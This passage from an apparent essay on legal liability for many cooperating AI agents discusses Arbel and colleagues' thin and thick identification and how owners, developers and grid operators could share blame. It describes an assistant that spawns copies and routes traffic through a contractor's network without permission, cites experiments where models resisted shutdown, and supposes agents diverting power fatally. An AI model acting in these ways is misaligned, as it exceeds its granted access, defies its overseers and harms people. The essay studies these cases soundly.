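The example so far assumes that we can count the agents. Arbel and colleagues show why this may be difficult. In their opening story, a user lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and enlists agents built on other companies' models, and together they route his traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen.

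They distinguish thin identification from thick identification. Thin identification connects each action to a human who is responsible for the AI system. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can give those agents reasons to behave.

They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one is useless, and the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both.

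By this method, 10,000 copies are one agent if they all want more digital minds to run and don't care which copy supplies the power. That agent takes 10 MW and can't claim that this made no difference. If each copy instead works only for its own user and doesn't care whether the others succeed, there are 10,000 agents, and each has a much better claim to have made no difference.

Arbel and colleagues want to make liability effective, but the way of counting agents that best deters them may not be the right way to determine who killed whom. Their method also requires knowing the agents' goals, which nobody can yet read reliably from a model's internal workings. Two copies may behave alike while having different goals. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy.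 They take this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, but a response to one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence of a system's goals.

Large groups of agents already exist. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task, according to its developers. Forty users with groups of that size could make 4,000 diversions, one per sub-agent. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, predicted in June 2025 that there would be billions of AI agents.

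### Who answers for the deaths

Suppose 6,000 people each own one of the agents that divert power, and each told their agent only to find cheap electricity. Investigators using thin identification would find all 6,000 owners, but perhaps none of them was careless. Arbel and colleagues argue that making only humans liable is inadequate because people often can't predict or supervise what their agents do. They compare it to a legal system that could punish an employer for a worker's crimes but never the worker.

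The law could still make the owners share the cost. If they divided it equally, each would pay for one and two-thirds deaths. An owner might reasonably object to paying so much for a kilowatt, but sharing the cost would give all owners a reason to ask what other agents were doing. In a Brazilian case that Arbel and colleagues mention, a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins had fathered a child and neither would admit to being the father, so a court ordered both to pay child support.

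The company that designed the agents may be more to blame than their owners. An owner sees one agent taking one kilowatt, but a company that sells 10,000 copies can work out what will happen if they all respond to the same price. If the company trained them to take any power they could reach, it also chose the policy that killed the residents. It is less responsible if it sold ordinary purchasing software that each owner configured differently.

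The grid operator can see the total without having to predict it. If it sees the supply to the houses fall to 700 W and does nothing, it lets the residents die. It can't claim that its own contribution was too small to matter, because it could prevent the deaths by refusing further diversions.

Fishing regulators deal with a similar problem, since no single boat depletes a fishery. Many set a total catch and divide it into quotas. A regulator in the valley could limit diversions to 2,000, which would leave each house with 800 W. If the residents had agreed to give up that much, an agent that took a kilowatt within its quota would not wrong them. An agent that exceeded its quota would break a rule even if its kilowatt made no difference to anyone. The regulator would need to set quotas for owners or companies rather than individual agents, because otherwise anyone could get a larger share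 by starting more copies.
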